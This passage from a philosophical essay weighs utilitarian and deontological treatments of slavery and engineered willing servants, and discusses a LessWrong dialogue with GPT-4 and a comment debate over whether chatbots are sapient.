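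The same post attributes other objections to people's difficulty with large numbers. Critics imagine a great harm to one person and a little extra pleasure for millions, and readers, according to the post, fail to grasp how much pleasure that is. This may be partly right when the numbers are enormous. But in the worked example, the total view justifies holding the unwilling slave if just 41 people gain one point each. The verdict is no easier to accept there, even though anyone can imagine 41 people.

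*Objections to Utilitarianism* explains such judgements more carefully, suggesting that they are sound responses to a question close to the one being asked. A reader who condemns the makers may be right that it is good for people to have a firm rule against what they did, or that anyone willing to do it probably has a bad character. The makers may also have been reckless, since nobody in real life could be sure that a captive they profited from was content. They would be taking a terrible risk with its life even if it turned out well. These judgements are all compatible with utilitarianism.

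This explanation fits some of the cases well. Kavka's couple sell a child to buy a yacht, and much of the disgust is obviously about them. It is less convincing about a slave in Juba who lives comfortably and wants to leave. Republicans say her position is wrong because she lives at her owner's mercy. That is part of the story, so a reader who objects to it has not misunderstood the case. To explain the judgement away, a utilitarian would have to show that people are objecting to misery they have wrongly imagined rather than to the owner's power over her.

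Varying the case can help to separate these explanations. Suppose someone condemns holding a slave whose welfare is 60 exactly as strongly as holding one whose welfare is −300. Either they think welfare doesn't affect how wrong slaveholding is, or they haven't taken in the figure of 60. If they agree that the second slave is worse off and has more to complain of, but still think neither owner had any right to hold anyone, they have taken in the figure and think something else matters too.

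The willing servant is the hardest case to judge by intuition, since nobody has met a being whose desires someone designed. Readers have to rely on comparisons with dogs, children raised in sects, or wives who defer to their husbands, and each comparison already suggests a verdict. Intuitions that favor creating the servant are also open to doubt, because people who would benefit from its work have a motive to find its happiness convincing.

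### When other theories have the same problem

Defenders of a theory often answer an objection by saying that rival theories do no better. *Objections to Utilitarianism* notes that an objection gives no reason to prefer a rival that is equally vulnerable to it. Petersen disagrees with Hurley and Weinberg about whether the rival theories are equally vulnerable in this case.

Petersen argues that followers of Kant, Aristotle and Mill all struggle to explain what would be wrong with making willing servants. He thinks the difficulty lies in population ethics and arises for any moral theory that gives some weight to well-being, not only for utilitarianism. Adopting a person-affecting view helps little. Such a view might explain why engineering a servile human is wrong by pointing to parents who hoped for a different child, but that explanation would not apply to humans grown in vats or to robots.

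Hurley and Weinberg claim that the non-identity problem is a problem only for consequentialists. Deontologists can say that one person violated another's claims without making her worse off. Consequentialists have no equivalent response because they recognise only better and worse outcomes.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides discuss different cases. Hurley and Weinberg mostly discuss people born to a disadvantage, such as the fourteen-year-old's child, but their account extends easily to a slave child, since any existing child plainly has a claim not to be held against her will. Petersen discusses a servant that wants to stay and is free to leave, and it is much less obvious which of its claims anyone violates. A deontologist can explain well how enslaving the child wrongs her without being able to explain how making the servant wrongs it.

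Even in Petersen's case, though, the theories have different problems. If making willing servants is wrong, a Kantian who cannot explain why has an incomplete theory, but the total view is false, because it implies that making them is often a duty.

The gap in explanation still matters, because repeated failure to explain why something is wrong is some evidence that it is not wrong. Petersen's argument seems most useful as a reason to be less confident that willing servitude is wrong, though it does not show that all moral theories do equally badly at explaining the judgement. That reason was stronger in 2007 than it is now, because other philosophers have since proposed several explanations that Petersen had not considered.

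Hurley and Weinberg show that deontologists can escape the non-identity problem, but not that all of them do. They criticise Rahul Kumar's principle that people responsible for a dependent must not let her suffer a serious harm they could have prevented without undue burden. Like them, Kumar wanted to explain wronging without appealing to outcomes. But if parents could have avoided a disability only by having a different child, they could not have prevented it for this child, so the non-identity problem remains. Whether a deontological theory escapes the problem depends on its account of wronging.

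Hurley and Weinberg's argument also succeeds only for the judgement that the child herself has been wronged. They accept that both sides can think it would have been better if the fourteen-year-old had waited to have a child. Someone who thinks, as Parfit did, that the girl's choice was bad but wronged nobody will not see what consequentialism has failed to explain. Hurley and Weinberg acknowledge at the end of their article that the dispute is then about fundamental theories of value and reasons.

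### Persuading someone who holds another theory

An argument can be valid, and even sound, without giving an opponent any reason to change their mind. "Every person has a right to be free, so no sum of benefits can justify slavery" will not persuade someone who thinks rights are only useful rules. "Holding the being produces a total of 50 and creating nobody produces 0, so we should hold it" will not persuade someone who denies that totals settle what one person may do to another. In each case, only someone who already accepts the theory behind the argument has reason to accept its premise.

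It is easy to assume the disputed conclusion without noticing. Hurley and Weinberg support their account by saying that people who fall ill from pollution appropriately resent the polluters, even if they would not have existed without the pollution. This is persuasive to readers who already think the polluters wronged those people, but readers who think nobody was wronged will say that the resentment, though understandable, is mistaken.

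Consequentialists make a similar mistake when they try to work out what a deontologist is thinking. *Deontology for Consequentialists* describes a deontologist who refuses to lie and a consequentialist who assumes she doubts that anyone could be sure enough that lying would turn out well. But she may refuse for a different reason, such as having once sworn an oath to be honest, and then removing every doubt about the consequences would not change her mind.

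*Objections to Utilitarianism* describes a thought experiment that looks more neutral. Each person affected by a choice is shut inside a suitcase, and the suitcases are shuffled so that nobody knows which position they occupy. Everyone would then want whatever the utilitarian recommends, and people who still object seem to be defending those who happen to be well placed.

Suppose there are a hundred people, each in a suitcase. One will be enslaved and lose 50 units of welfare, and the other 99 will gain 1 each. Everyone has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 50, which is an expected gain of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so everyone has a selfish reason to want the slavery to go ahead. A utilitarian will see this as a justification, while a deontologist will see it as proof that nobody is entitled to enslave the loser, who never agreed to the bet, just because the bet was good for everyone.

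The device does not even give a single answer for choices about creation, because somebody has to decide whether to include a suitcase for the being who may never exist. Including it favours something like the total view, and leaving it out favours the narrow person-affecting view, so the result depends on the question on which the two views disagree.

Arguments that begin from the opponent's own commitments do better. McMahan's criticism of Singer, for example, shows that a theory meant to protect persons from replacement fails to do so. The narrow view has a similar weakness, which a utilitarian can find disturbing without believing in rights. Its supporters care about what happens to actual people, but it gives makers a reason to ensure in advance that they can never free the slave who will actually exist.

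Restating a commitment can still help an undecided reader see what the theory involves and what they would have to give up to accept it. Hurley and Weinberg's account also shows that it is coherent to think the slave child has been wronged, which Parfit's argument had put in doubt. This result matters even if it would not have changed Parfit's mind.

### An exchange about paying the master

*Deontic Explorations In "Paying To Talk To Slaves"* (JenniferRM 2024), a dialogue written with the chatbot GPT-4 and posted on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a follower of Kant may pay a slave's master for the chance to talk to the slave. The author has GPT-4 itself in mind as the slave. The speakers conclude that no acceptable principle would permit the payment, because dealing with the slave through the master accepts and prolongs the slave's subjection.

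JenniferRM then notices that this might forbid far too much. If slaves had mined a metal used in internet routers, nobody would be allowed to go online. The chatbot answers that internet users do not intend to benefit from slavery. The conclusion is too broad even for people who share its starting point, for a simpler reason that the dialogue does not raise. Someone who buys a slave's freedom also has to pay the master, and a Kantian would hardly call that treating the slave as a mere means.

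Next, JenniferRM proposes a compromise. Someone who pays the master a certain sum each month might be free of blame if they also do more than that amount of damage to the system that tolerates slavery. JenniferRM admits that this "smacks of utilitarianism". The compromise assumes that a large enough good can cancel a wrong, which a strict Kantian denies. The chatbot raises an objection that would not trouble a utilitarian, that Kant's ethics is based on intentions and duties instead of outcomes.

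But the chatbot also makes two objections that a utilitarian should take seriously. It is hard to measure how much damage anyone has done to a system of slavery, and a rule allowing such offsets could give people an excuse to keep paying. These objections concern what would happen if people followed the proposal, so both sides have a reason to consider them. They are the only part of the conversation that might persuade someone who does not already agree.

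The dispute in the comments was about whether AI systems are sapient, not about moral theory. JenniferRM argued that slavery is bad and that if AI systems are sapient and have to work without pay, this is probably slavery, yet nobody acts as if anything is wrong. One commenter challenged the "if", arguing that people are untroubled because they do not think chatbots are sapient.

JenniferRM asked whether the commenter would then be willing to enslave a child who had not yet reached the last stage in Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development. The commenter said no, because children are sapient long before that stage, and added that any human old enough to be worth enslaving is already a person whom it would be wrong to enslave. JenniferRM took this to mean that child slavery is unprofitable, and replied with evidence of forced and child labour in Pakistan's brick and coal industries. The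 commenter explained that ten-year-olds who work in mines are already persons, so the evidence was consistent with the claim.

The question about children was a good one in principle, because it tested whether the commenter's standard for being a person would exclude beings who everyone agrees are people. The commenter's standard did not exclude them. That left no moral disagreement, since both sides thought it wrong to enslave a person and differed only over whether a chatbot is one. Arguing further about slavery could not settle that, because a chatbot can be enslaved only if it is a person.

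Each of them also had an explanation of why other people were mistaken. JenniferRM blamed ignorance and a publicity campaign against Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had said one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The commenter thought Lemoine had seen a mind in the chatbot's answers much as people see faces in clouds. Explanations like these can account for an error once someone has shown that there is one, but until then both sides can offer them equally well.

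### Principles and verdicts on cases

When a plausible principle conflicts with a firm verdict on a case, most moral philosophers seek reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and verdicts until they have the most plausible combination. This method doesn't settle whether to revise the principle or the verdict, and people differ on that partly because of temperament.

The case for trusting principles is partly historical. *All My Writings On Utilitarianism* argues that utilitarians have a long record of defending ideas that seemed strange and turned out to be right. Mill argued for women's right to vote when most of Parliament thought it absurd. Slavery once seemed natural to many decent people, though it violated the principle that everyone's interests matter equally. If verdicts on cases can be that wrong, a verdict against an unfamiliar practice could be wrong too.

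Nobody can consistently keep every moral judgement that seems right. In the mere addition paradox, judgements about particular populations that each seem right together imply the repugnant conclusion. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to give up at least one of those judgements, and needs a general reason for choosing which.

History also supports the other side. Aristotle defended slavery with the general theory that some people are slaves by nature. Many readers turned against slavery after reading what had happened to one slave, such as Frederick Douglass. Utilitarianism's record would also have to include its failures, and nobody has compiled them.

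Principles rest on intuitions, just as verdicts about cases do. *It's good to create happy people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out two competing intuitions. One is that love and friendship are good, so it is good to create people who will have them. The other is that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone, so creating a happy person is neutral. Both are general and sound obvious, so advice to trust general principles does not help anyone choose between them. Considering the creation of a miserable slave does help. If nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone who would have existed anyway, creating the slave is neutral too, and most people reject the principle as soon as they see this.

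A moral verdict deserves more trust when it stays the same however the case is worded, when people with nothing to gain share it, and when it concerns something people have experienced. The verdict against holding an unwilling slave for profit meets all three conditions. Slavery has existed for thousands of years, and those who endured it have left extensive testimony. The verdict against making a contented servant that is free to leave deserves less trust, because it varies with the description and nobody has met such a being.

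A moral principle deserves the most trust in cases like those that made it plausible. People find it obvious that more welfare is better when they think of a doctor who can cure either one patient or five. In that case, the patients already exist and none of them has to serve the others. The example gives much weaker support to adding up the welfare of beings who might never exist, or to weighing a slave's losses against the owner's gains.
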